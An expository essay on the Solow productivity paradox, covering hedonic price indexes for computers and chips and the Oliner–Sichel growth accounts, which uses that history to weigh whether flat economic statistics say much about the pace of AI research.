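# Computing's own productivity boom during the Solow paradox, and what it implies for AI research

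## The productivity paradox and the argument drawn from it

The productivity paradox, or Solow paradox, is that computing advanced rapidly while productivity in the economy as a whole grew slowly. In the United States it lasted from roughly 1973 to 1995. The price of computing power fell steeply over those years and businesses bought computers in large numbers, yet output per hour worked grew far more slowly than it had in the decades after the Second World War. Economists have argued about the reasons since the 1980s.

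Some people who write about the future of artificial intelligence use the episode to make a different argument. If computer makers could advance that fast for twenty years and barely show up in national statistics, AI research might do the same, and steady economic figures would then be weak evidence that little is happening in the field.

### Solow's remark

The paradox is named after Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On July 12, 1987, the New York Times Book Review printed his review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who directed the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy. Cohen and Zysman argued that the United States could not live as a "post-industrial" service economy. Solow found this argument convincing, but he faulted them for claiming that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing, and that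 American industry had failed to exploit it, while saying they did not need to show any break in the pattern of productivity growth.

Solow (1987), in *We'd Better Watch Out*, called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place and was a little embarrassed that productivity growth had slowed at the same time, in Japan as well as in America. His next sentence is the one people remember: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

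In context, Solow's remark was about factories that use computers, not about whether the firms that make computers were getting better at making them. The AI argument is about the makers, so it draws more on the episode than on Solow's point. Solow also changed his assessment as the figures changed. In 2000 he told the New York Times, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics," according to a reader's comment on *Solow's computer age quote*, a Stand-Up Economist blog post that traces the remark's original source.

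### Two measures, and the slowdown after 1973

Economists measure productivity, the ratio of output to inputs, in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Multifactor productivity (MFP), which many sources call total factor productivity (TFP), is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, including machines and buildings. A company that gives each clerk a better machine may well raise its labour productivity, but its MFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra machinery accounts for.

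Statisticians don't observe MFP directly. They take output growth, subtract the part that growth in inputs explains, and call the remainder MFP growth. As the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) points out, any error in measuring capital or labour therefore ends up in the MFP figure. New technology raises MFP, as do better management, economies of scale and changes in how firms organise production.

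Both measures slowed sharply after 1973, though studies divide the years differently. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998), a review of the debate written at the Brookings Institution, compares 1948–73 with all the years since. Kevin Stiroh and Robert McGuckin start their later period in 1979 in *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). Eldridge (1999), using Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates, starts her earlier period in 1959 and covers only the business sector.

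| Account | Measure | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplett | Labour productivity | 2.9% (1948–73) | 1.1% (after 1973) |
| Triplett | MFP | 1.9% (1948–73) | 0.2% (after 1973) |
| Stiroh and McGuckin | Labour productivity | 3.4% (1948–73) | 1.2% (1979–97) |
| Stiroh and McGuckin | MFP | 2.2% (before the slowdown) | 0.3% (1979–94) |
| Eldridge | Labour productivity | about 3% (1959–73) | just over 1% (after 1973) |

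The choice of years matters most for multifactor productivity (MFP). Using accounts for 35 sectors, Stiroh and McGuckin also report that MFP fell 0.3% a year in 1973–79, a period that a comparison starting in 1979 leaves out. But the slowdown appears in these accounts whichever dates are compared. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at 2.9% annual growth and in about 63 years at 1.1%.

The low rate was also steady. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour productivity growth in private business at 1.3% a year for 1973–79, 1.2% for 1979–90 and 1.3% for 1990–97. Personal computers spread through American offices during the middle period, but average growth barely changed.

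Triplett thinks that Solow must have meant MFP, and notes that labour productivity slowed as well, so the puzzle remains under either measure. Stiroh and McGuckin list four possible causes of the slowdown, and report no consensus on them: the energy crisis, heavier regulation, the end of the Bretton Woods currency system and a return to normal after two exceptional decades. They also point out that nobody knows what productivity growth would have been without computers, and it might have been even lower. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes as a dissenter, went further and said that the slowdown was a real problem "but not a computer problem". In his view, the slowdown and the spread of computers happened to coincide, and slow growth in the whole economy tells us rather little about computers.

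### An economy with two sectors

Productivity can grow quickly in one sector but slowly in the whole economy, because a sector's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth. The producing sector consists of the industries that make a technology, here computers and semiconductors, and the using sectors are the industries that buy it and work with it. Economists calculate a sector's contribution to the economy's MFP growth by multiplying the sector's own MFP growth by its output weight, which is its sales divided by the economy's total output.

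Take an invented economy with an output of $100 billion. Computer makers sell $2 billion of it, all to final buyers, and everyone else produces the other $98 billion. At first both sectors raise their MFP by 2% a year, and so the aggregate also grows by 2%. Then progress in computer making jumps to 20% a year while the rest of the economy slows to 0.2%:

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.4% + 0.196% ≈ 0.6%

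Computer making now improves ten times as fast as before, and the aggregate has slowed by more than two thirds. Had the computer makers slowed down along with everyone else, the aggregate would have been 0.2%. The entire boom is worth 0.4 percentage points. Yet those 0.4 points are also two thirds of all the MFP growth that remains, so the same sector can look negligible or dominant depending on whether one compares it with total output or with total productivity growth. (The actual share in the United States was smaller: Stiroh and McGuckin put it at up to a third in the 1980s.)

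The using sector also gains, through capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked. Suppose that computers make up 2% of the sector's costs and that the computing power behind each hour of work grows by 20% a year. This adds 0.02 × 20% = 0.4 points to the sector's labour productivity growth, raising it from 0.2% to 0.6%. None of this gain enters the sector's MFP, because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and so have already counted the better machines as more input. Computers' real share of costs was lower than 2%. Triplett reports that they supplied under 2% of capital services, and total costs also include wages.

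### The argument in four steps

The argument from computing to AI has four steps, which need different kinds of support:

1. A producing sector can improve very fast while the aggregate barely moves.
2. Flat aggregates are therefore weak evidence against rapid progress inside such a sector.
3. AI research could be a sector of this kind.
4. AI research could reach transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, before broad economic gains appear.

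If the measurements of computing progress are sound, the computing case supports the opening claim about as well as history can. Measured GDP growth depends largely on the weight each good gets, and a good's weight can shrink as the technology behind it improves. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, illustrates this with apples and brass in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). Both goods start at $1 a unit, and people consume three units of each. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to ten cents, and consumption rises to fifteen units. Output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50, because brass has become too cheap to count for much. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and that a smooth GDP curve is almost no evidence about how smoothly AI will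 develop.

That claim is somewhat too strong for US data. As Wentworth himself notes, the official US figures have used chained prices since 1996, which are updated throughout the period being measured rather than fixed at its end. Under chaining, a revolution in one good raises measured growth for some years, until the good's price has fallen so far that its weight is small. If buyers respond to the lower price by spending more on the good in total, its weight need not fall at all.

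Flat aggregate productivity growth is weak evidence against a boom in a small sector. In the two-sector example, a boom in computing shifts aggregate MFP growth by 0.4 points. The estimates of US MFP growth before 1973 in the two 1998 papers range from a little over 1.6% to 2.2%, so differences in coverage and method alone can change the estimate by more than the boom would. But as AI developers' sales grow relative to the economy, a flat aggregate becomes harder to reconcile with very fast progress among them. The weakness of the evidence also does not show that a boom is happening. Economists know that computing advanced quickly because they measured computers, and they could not have learned this from the national totals.

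The history of computers cannot establish that AI research is a comparable sector. Computer makers sold machines at market prices, so statisticians could compare price with performance. Much of what AI researchers produce stays inside the company as better training methods or a stronger internal model, and has no price. The evidence therefore has to come from the developers. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its staff went from writing code by hand to supervising agents that write whole files. It also treats AI that builds its own successors as a serious possibility.

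Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. They raise the possibility that AI systems might keep improving on AI research benchmarks without improving at other work that the economy values, a further complication with no close counterpart in computing. Such progress would be real, but it would not show up in aggregate statistics and would fall far short of transformative AI.

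The last step also depends on how "transformative AI" is defined. If the term means AI that has already changed the economy, such AI cannot arrive before its economic effects. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, instead defines it as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if everyone used it wherever doing so was profitable. Under her definition, the capability can exist for some time before the growth does, so the claim makes sense.

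Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, quotes Cotra's definition in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) and gives several reasons why decisive effects could precede growth. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, all of which takes years. He also describes a "sonic boom" in which research tools improve one another so quickly that, by the time any one generation has raised world growth above 3% a year, several stronger generations already exist. Kokotajlo is concerned with a somewhat different endpoint from transformative AI, a "point of no return" after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He says that his arguments are not conclusive.

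Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but growth in world output accelerated only around 1850. A commenter cited population figures for Britain to argue that European growth in 1700 was already fast by earlier standards, and Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

The sonic boom requires a strong feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model such loops and find, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that they are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. The slow aggregate productivity growth of the 1980s has no bearing on how strong these loops are.

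In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of a researcher's tasks require more than pure reasoning. Researchers must also act independently, handle several kinds of input and stay coherent through long projects. An AI system able to do the whole job could therefore do most other jobs as well, and most of its economic value would come from doing them. If so, there would be no long period in which AI could transform research and nothing else. This is a strong objection to the view that research will be automated decades before office work. It is weaker on timing, because a system able to do most jobs would not necessarily be doing them yet, and AI might speed up research considerably before it can do a researcher's entire job.

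### The opposing reading

The same history also supports a quite different view, that AI will change the economy gradually. Computing was one of the clearest cases of sustained technical progress that economists have measured, yet the wider economy grew slowly for two decades. Someone who holds this view can cite every fact in the paradox without disputing the progress in AI laboratories.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis make a similar argument. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that they searched some 490,000 corporate earnings calls and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity described gains that executives still expected. Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists, quoted Solow's remark and compared AI with electricity, which took several decades to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it. His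 colleague Aakash Kalyani said that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of three to five years for AI would be a huge change from precedent. Ozkan allowed that some gains may not show up in the statistics, because whatever AI makes abundant also becomes less valuable. This is similar to Wentworth's point about brass.

The two readings agree on what happened inside and outside computing. They disagree on whether the effects of AI must pass through the sectors that use it, at the pace at which firms reorganise. Effects on economy-wide growth must, and there the computing case supports the gradual view. The last step of the AI argument avoids this constraint only because it concerns what AI could do, or what a few actors could do with it, before most firms have adopted it. Computing offers a weak parallel, which counts somewhat against a sudden break. The personal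 computer had become the dominant form of computer investment well before aggregate productivity growth recovered, and no abrupt transformation followed. However, computers of that era could not take over the research that improved them, and the precedent provides no evidence on whether AI systems can.

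## Price indexes: how the computing boom was measured

The computing boom looks much smaller when measured by spending than by performance. The stock of computers in the United States tripled between 1980 and 1990 when measured by what owners paid for them, but grew 10.5 times when adjusted for quality. Ilkka Tuomi compares the two figures in *Economic productivity in the Knowledge Society* because he distrusts the second, for reasons discussed below.

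Most of the gap comes from the price index. Statisticians usually calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales in dollars by an index of its prices. An index that tracks the price of a machine gives roughly the number of machines sold, while a quality-adjusted index, which tracks the price of a fixed amount of performance, gives roughly the amount of performance sold. *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000) compares quality adjustment to pricing strawberries by weight instead of by the box.

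The choice matters a great deal for computers because makers tended to improve their machines while keeping prices roughly the same. Between 1995 and 1999, the average price of a desktop computer fell 8.7% a year and that of a portable 4.6%, while the official quality-adjusted index for personal computers fell 33.3% a year.

### Building a hedonic index

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to track the price of the same model from month to month, which statisticians call the matched-model method. It works well for products that change slowly, but a computer model may disappear within a year or two, and its replacement has no earlier price to compare with.

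A hedonic index avoids this problem by estimating what buyers pay for each feature. Wasshausen and Moulton (2006), in *The role of hedonic methods in measuring real GDP*, write the relationship as p = h(c), where p is a model's price and c is a list of its characteristics, such as speed and memory. The name dates from the late 1930s, when the economist Court applied the method to cars, reasoning that features like power and interior room added to people's happiness.

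Here is an example with invented numbers. In the first year, computer A has a speed of 100 megahertz and 20 megabytes of memory, and it costs $1,000. Computer B is 50 megahertz faster and costs $200 more, so buyers are paying $4 per megahertz. Computer C has A's speed but 20 more megabytes, and it also costs $200 more, which makes memory $10 per megabyte. Real prices never line up this neatly, so statisticians use a regression, a calculation that finds the coefficients that best fit all the models on sale. Suppose that they run it separately for each year:

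Year 1: price = 400 + 4 × speed + 10 × memory

Year 2: price = 300 + 2.5 × speed + 7.5 × memory

Next they choose a fixed specification, such as computer A's, and calculate its price from each year's equation. The price is $1,000 in the first year and $700 in the second, so the index falls from 100 to 70. This works even if no shop sells computer A in the second year.

Finally, they divide sales by the index. Suppose makers sell 1,000 computers each year at an average of $1,000, but the typical machine in the second year has 160 megahertz and 40 megabytes. Sales are $1 million in both years. Real output in the second year, at first-year prices, is $1 million ÷ 0.70, or about $1.43 million, which is 43% growth. As a check, the first year's equation gives a price of $1,440 for the newer machine, which implies nearly the same growth, 44%.

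If the makers used the same labour, materials and equipment in both years, their MFP also rose by 43%. Someone who only counted the machines would have found no growth in output or productivity.

Statistical agencies use several variants of the hedonic method. One is to pool the years in a single regression and add a variable for the date, whose coefficient measures the price change not explained by the characteristics. Another is to compare prices of the same model over time wherever possible and use hedonic coefficients only when a new model replaces an old one. Wasshausen and Moulton illustrate the second method with a made-up laptop that costs $1,000. Its successor costs $1,200 and is 100 megahertz faster. At $3.50 per megahertz, the extra speed is worth $350, so the quality-adjusted price is $850. The index therefore falls 15%, even though the sticker price has risen 20%.

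### The official index of 1985

Gregory Chow, working at IBM, applied the method to mainframes in the 1960s and found that their quality-adjusted prices fell by more than 20% a year between 1960 and 1965. Official statistics did not reflect such declines for nearly two decades. Until then, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, had no acceptable price index for computers and held their price constant. A mainframe with ten times the power of its predecessor and the same price therefore counted as the same amount of output.

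In December 1985 the BEA replaced this assumption with hedonic indexes developed jointly with IBM. The indexes covered processors, disk drives, printers, display terminals and tape drives for 1972–84, and the BEA used other studies to extend them back to 1969 (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021, *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*). It added personal computers in 1987, and in 1991 it extended the series back to 1959.

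So when Solow made his remark in July 1987, the national accounts had included the new index for a year and a half. The official output figures already reflected the computer makers' boom, but aggregate productivity growth was still slow.

The BEA did not introduce quality-adjusted indexes for memory chips and microprocessors until January 1996, with figures starting in 1981. The memory chip indexes use the price per bit of storage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began using a matched-model index for semiconductors in 1997 in its producer price index, a separate official series. Jorgenson (2004) points out in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* that the BLS did not revise its earlier figures, so anyone who takes chip prices for the 1970s and 1980s from that index will miss most of the decline.

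### How fast prices fell

Between 1959 and 2005 the BEA's index for business investment in computers and related equipment fell by an average of 16.9% a year. Over 46 years this cuts the price of a fixed amount of performance to about one five-thousandth. Studies of particular products and periods mostly find faster declines:

| Product | Years | Average fall per year | Compiled or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
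| Mainframes | 1960–65 | 21% | Landefeld and Grimm |
| Mainframes | 1972–84 | 14% to 19% | Landefeld and Grimm |
| Personal computers | 1976–89 | 18% | Landefeld and Grimm |
| Personal computers | 1989–94 | 32% | Landefeld and Grimm |
| Personal computers | 1994–99 | 39% | Landefeld and Grimm |
| Memory chips | 1974–96 | about 37% | Jorgenson |
| Logic chips | 1985–96 | about 50% | Jorgenson |

The two chip rates follow from the total declines that Jorgenson reports. Memory prices fell by a factor of 27,270 in 22 years, and prices of logic chips, which process data, fell by a factor of 1,938 in 11 years. Jorgenson gives higher annual rates, 40.9% and 54.1%, but these do not match his factors over the stated years. Computer prices fell more slowly than chip prices because chips made up less than half of a computer's cost.

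The table also shows that the decline sped up. At 18% a year, the price of a given level of performance halves every three and a half years, and at 39% it halves in under a year and a half. Jorgenson dates a sharp acceleration in the decline of chip prices to 1994 and 1995, when the industry moved from a three-year product cycle to a two-year one. The fastest declines therefore came as the productivity paradox was ending. During most of the paradox, prices fell far faster than in other industries but much more slowly than in the late 1990s.

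### The cost of a computation

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected data on 253 devices, from early calculating machines to modern computers, to estimate how many standard computations each performed per second and what each computation cost. He did not use hedonic regressions. One unit of computing power is that of a person working by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Nordhaus tested early machines mainly on addition, later ones with formulas that combine speed with memory and other features, and still later ones with the benchmark programs that computer scientists run to compare machines.

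The inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the era of manual calculation and 2006, with nearly all of the decline after 1945. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which look much larger than ordinary percentages when change is fast. Converted to ordinary percentages, his estimates are declines of about 30% a year in 1965–75, 19% in 1975–85, 52% in 1985–95 and 46% after that.

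The paradox, which ran from 1973 to 1995, therefore included both the slowest and the fastest decade of computing progress since the war. Nordhaus could not explain the slow stretch, and his two ways of dividing the years place it somewhat differently. Even so, aggregate productivity growth was about the same in both decades. Computing is a stronger precedent because its progress sped up during the paradox without an immediate rise in aggregate productivity growth.

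Nordhaus finds that the price of computing fell much faster than official figures show. For the years since 1969, he finds a logarithmic decline of about 51% a year, against roughly 20% for the BEA's index of computers and related equipment. One reason he gives is that hedonic indexes mostly rely on the features of components, which may be poor guides to how fast the whole machine runs. The other is that computers do much more than compute, so their price also covers parts and services that became cheaper more slowly than processors. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809, of which $218 was for the processor and the rest was for drives, ports, software and assembly.

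He considers the second reason more important, but his own illustration suggests its effect is small. If computation had shrunk from all of a computer's value in 1965 to a quarter of it in 2005, leaving out everything else would raise the annual decline only from 45% to 48%. Much of the gap must have other causes. The choice of series matters little for the computing precedent, since even the slower one shows very rapid progress.

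### Chip prices and Intel's margins

Microprocessors are the clearest case of progress that average prices do not show. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2005) uses industry estimates of Intel's prices, shipments and costs for 1993–99. Intel typically introduced a chip at $600 to $1,000 and cut its price to under $100 by the time it left the market, but by then a better chip had arrived at the old starting price. The average price therefore fell only 2.1% per quarter, while a matched-model index, which follows each chip over its life, fell 24.4% per quarter. Aizcorbe attributes the difference of 22.3 percentage points to better chips.

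She then asks how much of the fall reflects productivity. Economists often infer an industry's MFP growth from how fast its prices fall, but a company can also cut prices by accepting a smaller profit. Intel's margin over manufacturing cost shrank from 88% of revenue in 1993 to 73% in 1999 as competition grew. This accounts for about 6 of the 24 points, so an economist who attributed the whole price decline to productivity would have overstated the gain by about a third. The manufacturing cost of an average chip rose by 3.7% every three months, because each new family of chips was harder to make than the last.

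Aizcorbe's data overlap with only the last years of the paradox and cover a company that dominated its market, while makers of memory chips faced much stiffer competition. But her result is a reason to treat productivity figures derived from prices as estimates, even when the prices are right.

Official statistics later erred in the opposite direction, understating how fast prices fell. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel built a hedonic index of microprocessor prices that stayed close to the official producer price index until 2004. Between 2008 and 2013, their index fell 43% a year, while the official one fell only 8%.

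Byrne and colleagues blame a change in how Intel set prices. During the 2000s, they say, the company's posted prices began to change much less over a chip's life. Suppose an old chip stays at $300 after one twice as fast arrives, also at $300. A matched-model index follows the old chip and records no change, although $300 now buys double the speed. The method had worked in the 1990s because Intel cut the price of old chips when new ones appeared, so the index fell as chips improved.

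This error came too late to affect measurements of the paradox years, but it shows that a rapid advance can drop out of official statistics because a company changed its pricing. The cost of computing has kept falling, though *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

### Whether the index created the boom

The boom is so much smaller in dollars that one may suspect quality adjustment created it. Edward Denison, a founder of national accounting methods who had run the national accounts at the BEA until 1982, made an early version of this objection in 1989. He argued strongly against the new index, saying that the fall in computer prices was suspect because it was unprecedented. He also held that hedonic indexes measure what buyers will pay for better quality, when the national accounts should measure what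 that quality costs to produce.

Triplett answers the first point with other cases. Researchers found similar price declines for computers in France, even faster ones for semiconductors, and comparable ones for medical scanners and for cars in the early twentieth century. The computer figures looked unique because official statistics had missed the others. On the second point, he argues that one can interpret hedonic prices from either the buyers' or the producers' side, and that no evidence shows the two diverging for computers.

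Most of those other cases also rest on hedonic methods, so they cannot rule out a flaw in the method. Two other checks test it better. Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms built a matched-model index of personal computer prices from quarterly sales data, with no adjustment for speed, memory or anything else. Landefeld and Grimm report that between late 1994 and late 1998 this index fell 30.6% a year for desktops, while a hedonic index fell 31.0%. For notebooks the figures were 24.6% and 26.3%. The prices of old models had to fall by about as much as the regression estimated the new models' advantages were worth.

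The other check is Nordhaus's direct measurement. To see whether his long series, which links several different tests, had drifted from reality, a colleague timed an ordinary personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper on this test, compared with 410 billion times in the linked series. An error of that size is trivial next to the growth being measured.

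Tuomi makes a more philosophical objection, that statisticians who use quality-adjusted prices count smaller transistors as economic growth by definition. He asks why they count the transistors on a chip instead of the chips. They don't count smaller cars as more output. He adds that prices are a poor guide to productivity when a chip sells for many times what it costs to make. One early Pentium chip launched at $1,000, and by the end of that year Intel was making them for about $53 each.

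The last point has some force, and Aizcorbe's figures show how much of one company's price decline came from its margin. The charge of circularity is less convincing, because hedonic methods don't guarantee a falling price. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced them for video recorders and for rents, measured prices rose slightly faster than before. Computer prices fell so far because engineers had made machines that did more for the same money, which anyone could confirm by timing them. Tuomi is right that choosing performance as the unit of output is a judgment about what matters, but that judgment is easy to defend if the question is whether the makers of a technology were improving it.

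He is also right that adjusting one industry alone makes it stand out. Griliches, who did much to bring hedonic methods into official statistics, saw nothing wrong with the computer index but called it "a unique adjustment" because no other high-tech product had received the same treatment. Better indexes for other products might reduce the computer makers' share of total productivity growth, but would not reduce their own rate of progress.

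Landefeld and Grimm estimate that adjusting for quality change in computers added at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to measured GDP growth in 1995–99, when GDP grew by more than 4% a year.

### Whether more performance was worth more to users

Performance per dollar rose enormously, but each unit of performance may have been worth less to users from one year to the next. People who argue about price indexes often confuse performance with its value to users.

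When computing is expensive, a business uses it only for the most valuable jobs, such as payroll. As the price falls, the business adds less valuable jobs, eventually using spare capacity to draw icons on a screen. In standard theory, buyers keep adding computing power until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so the value of that last unit falls with the price. Nordhaus thinks this is roughly what happened, and concludes that the growth in computer power did not bring equally large gains in welfare.

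Office computer users often made the same point in the 1990s, complaining that they had needed a quarter of their old computer's capacity, needed only a tenth of the new one's, and still took as long to type a letter. Triplett replies that this is no reason to change the price index. The buyer paid for the capacity, and whether an older machine would have been enough doesn't affect the price of computing. He adds that some of the extra power went into making computers easier to use.

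The reply is a sound defence of the index, but it does not answer the user's complaint. A maker can double the performance it produces from the same inputs while the office that buys the machine gains almost nothing. The maker's gains are enough to show that a producing sector can improve very fast, but showing what computers did for everyone else requires evidence from users.

Feenstra and Knittel suggest in *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* that people buy powerful computers partly to run future software. Some of the price they pay for speed and memory would then reflect later benefits, so conventional hedonic methods may overstate how fast personal computer prices fell.

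The economist McCarthy argued in 1997 that the official index fell too fast for another reason. Computers often come bundled with software, whose price was falling more slowly than that of hardware, and the index accounted only for the hardware. Triplett shows that leaving out software instead makes the index fall too slowly. Statisticians start from the price of the whole bundle and subtract the value of improvements in speed and memory, but they subtract nothing for extra or improved software. This holds as long as leaving software out of the regression does not distort its estimated prices for speed and memory.

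### Chip makers, computer makers and the total

Even with the right price for computers, statisticians can credit the wrong industry with productivity gains. Critics raised this problem soon after 1985, when the BEA was adjusting the price of computers for quality but not yet the price of the chips inside them. This made computer makers look more productive than they were, because much of the improvement in computers came from better parts.

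Another invented example shows why the total can still be right. In an economy with an output of $5,000 billion, computer makers sell $100 billion of computers and buy $20 billion of chips, the chip makers' entire output. Suppose the official chip price falls too slowly, so measured growth in real chip output is 10 percentage points a year too low.

The chip makers' MFP growth is then also 10 points too low. Their output weight is 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4%, so their contribution to the economy's MFP growth is 0.04 points too low. The same error makes the computer makers seem to use fewer chips than they do. Chips are a fifth of their costs, so their MFP growth comes out 2 points too high. Their output weight is 2%, so their contribution is 0.04 points too high, which cancels the error in the chip makers' contribution.

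Errors in chip prices cancel because one industry's output is the other's input. They still cancel if some of the chips go into cars or telephones, since the makers of those products then receive the undeserved credit. They don't cancel when chips are exported or imported, because the buyer or seller with the offsetting error is then abroad. Errors in the price of finished computers don't cancel either, because businesses and households buy computers as final goods.

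For the years before the BEA had chip indexes, separate figures for chip makers and computer makers are much less reliable than a combined figure. The combined figure is also the relevant one for the producing sector.

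## Growth accounts: how much growth came from computer producers

Between 1974 and 1990, the makers of computers and chips supplied about half of the multifactor productivity (MFP) growth in American business. But MFP grew only 0.4% a year, so they contributed just 0.2 percentage points a year. These estimates come from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who published a series of growth accounts from 1994 onwards, mostly while at the Federal Reserve Board. A growth account divides output growth among its sources, such as more labour, more machinery and higher MFP.

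### The weighting formula

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, divide American business outside farming into three sectors: computer makers, semiconductor makers and all other industries. They treat chips purely as parts that the other two sectors buy. Computer making therefore covers the design and assembly of machines, but not the production of the chips inside them. Their formula is:

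Aggregate MFP growth = C × (computer makers' MFP growth) + (1 − C) × (other industries' MFP growth) + S × (chip makers' MFP growth)

C and S are the output weights of computers and chips.

The weights add up to more than 100% because C and 1 − C already make 100%, and S is added to that. Chip sales therefore count twice, once on their own and once in the price of the computers that contain them.

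An invented example shows why the formula needs this double counting. An economy has a final output of $100 billion, and its chip makers sell $1 billion of chips to other industries. The chip makers learn to make the same chips with 10% less labour and capital, while no other industry improves. This frees $0.1 billion of inputs, which the other industries can use to produce another $0.1 billion of goods. Total output therefore rises 0.1% with no additional labour or capital. The formula gives the same figure when it multiplies the chip makers' weight of 1% by their 10% improvement, but without the double counting it would give zero.

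Evsey Domar proposed these weights in 1961, and Charles Hulten justified them formally in 1978. *Information Technology and Productivity* (Oliner and Sichel, 2002) shows that treating every industry that sells final goods as if it owned the plants that make its chips gives the same total.

### Inferring productivity from prices

Oliner and Sichel calculate MFP growth in computers and chips from prices, because the data on quantities are harder to get. If profit margins stay the same, a product's price rises as fast as the cost of its inputs, minus the producer's MFP growth. Turned around, this becomes:

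MFP growth = growth in input costs − growth in price

A company whose price falls 20% a year while its wages and other costs stay flat will soon go out of business unless it gets about 20% more from its inputs each year.

Some of the fall in computer prices came from cheaper chips, which are a large part of computer makers' costs. According to the 2002 paper, chip prices fell 28.9% a year between 1974 and 1990 relative to prices in the rest of the economy, and computer prices fell 19.3%. (Oliner and Sichel use logarithmic rates throughout. In ordinary terms, 28.9% is a fall of about 25%.) They assume that chips make up 30% of a computer maker's costs, so cheaper chips account for 0.30 × 28.9, or 8.7 points, almost half of the fall in computer prices. The remaining 10.6 points are the computer makers' own advantage in productivity growth over other industries.

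Finally, Oliner and Sichel set MFP growth in all other industries so that the weighted sum equals the official total from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

They also assume that labour and capital costs rise at the same rate in all three sectors. An error of a couple of points would hardly matter, because chip prices were falling by more than 25% a year. Changes in profit margins are a more serious concern. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel dismissed this concern because Intel's net profit had risen from an average of 20% of sales in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99. But Aizcorbe found that Intel's margin over manufacturing cost shrank over much the same period, so the estimates for the late 1990s are probably somewhat too high.

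Shrinking margins can't explain much of the longer price decline. A relative price that falls 28.9% a year for 17 years falls by a factor of about 136. If a company's margin shrank from 88% of revenue, Intel's level in 1993, to zero, its price would fall only by a factor of about eight.

### The results for 1974–99

The 2000 paper gives these estimates for three periods:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
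|---|---|---|---|
| **MFP growth per year** | | | |
| Computers | 11.6% | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| Semiconductors | 30.9% | 22.7% | 45.0% |
| All other industries | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.63% |
| **Output weight** | | | |
| Computers | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Semiconductors | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| All other industries | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| **Contribution in percentage points** | | | |
| Computers | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
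| Semiconductors | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| All other industries | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| **Aggregate MFP growth per year** | 0.40% | 0.57% | 1.25% |

For 1974–90 the multiplication is:

1.0% × 11.6% + 0.3% × 30.9% + 99.0% × 0.21% = 0.116% + 0.093% + 0.208% ≈ 0.42%

This figure is slightly above the 0.40% in the table because Oliner and Sichel multiply each year's figures and then average the results. The same calculation gives 0.57% for 1991–95 and 1.24% for 1996–99.

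With these rates compounded over the 17 years from 1974 to 1990, computer makers were getting about seven times as much output from the same inputs by the end, and chip makers about 190 times as much. All other industries together were getting less than 4% more, and all industries combined about 7% more.

The boom was obvious in the separate figures for computers and chips but barely visible in the aggregate. If MFP in the two industries had grown only as fast as in the rest of the economy, aggregate MFP growth would have been about 0.2% a year instead of 0.4%. That difference is small next to the slowdown after 1973, which Triplett put at 1.7 points. Because the two industries had a combined weight of only 1.3%, their MFP growth would have had to be another 77 percentage points a year higher to add one point to the aggregate.

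The contribution of 0.2 points is a firmer figure than the share of one half. With revised data, the 2002 paper puts the contribution of computers and chips at 0.19 points a year for 1974–90, almost the same as before. Software and communications equipment, which it counts separately, add 0.08 points. It puts aggregate MFP growth at 0.37% a year, so all these producers together supplied nearly three quarters of the total. Triplett reports aggregate MFP growth of 0.2% a year after 1973, and computers and chips alone would account for all of that.

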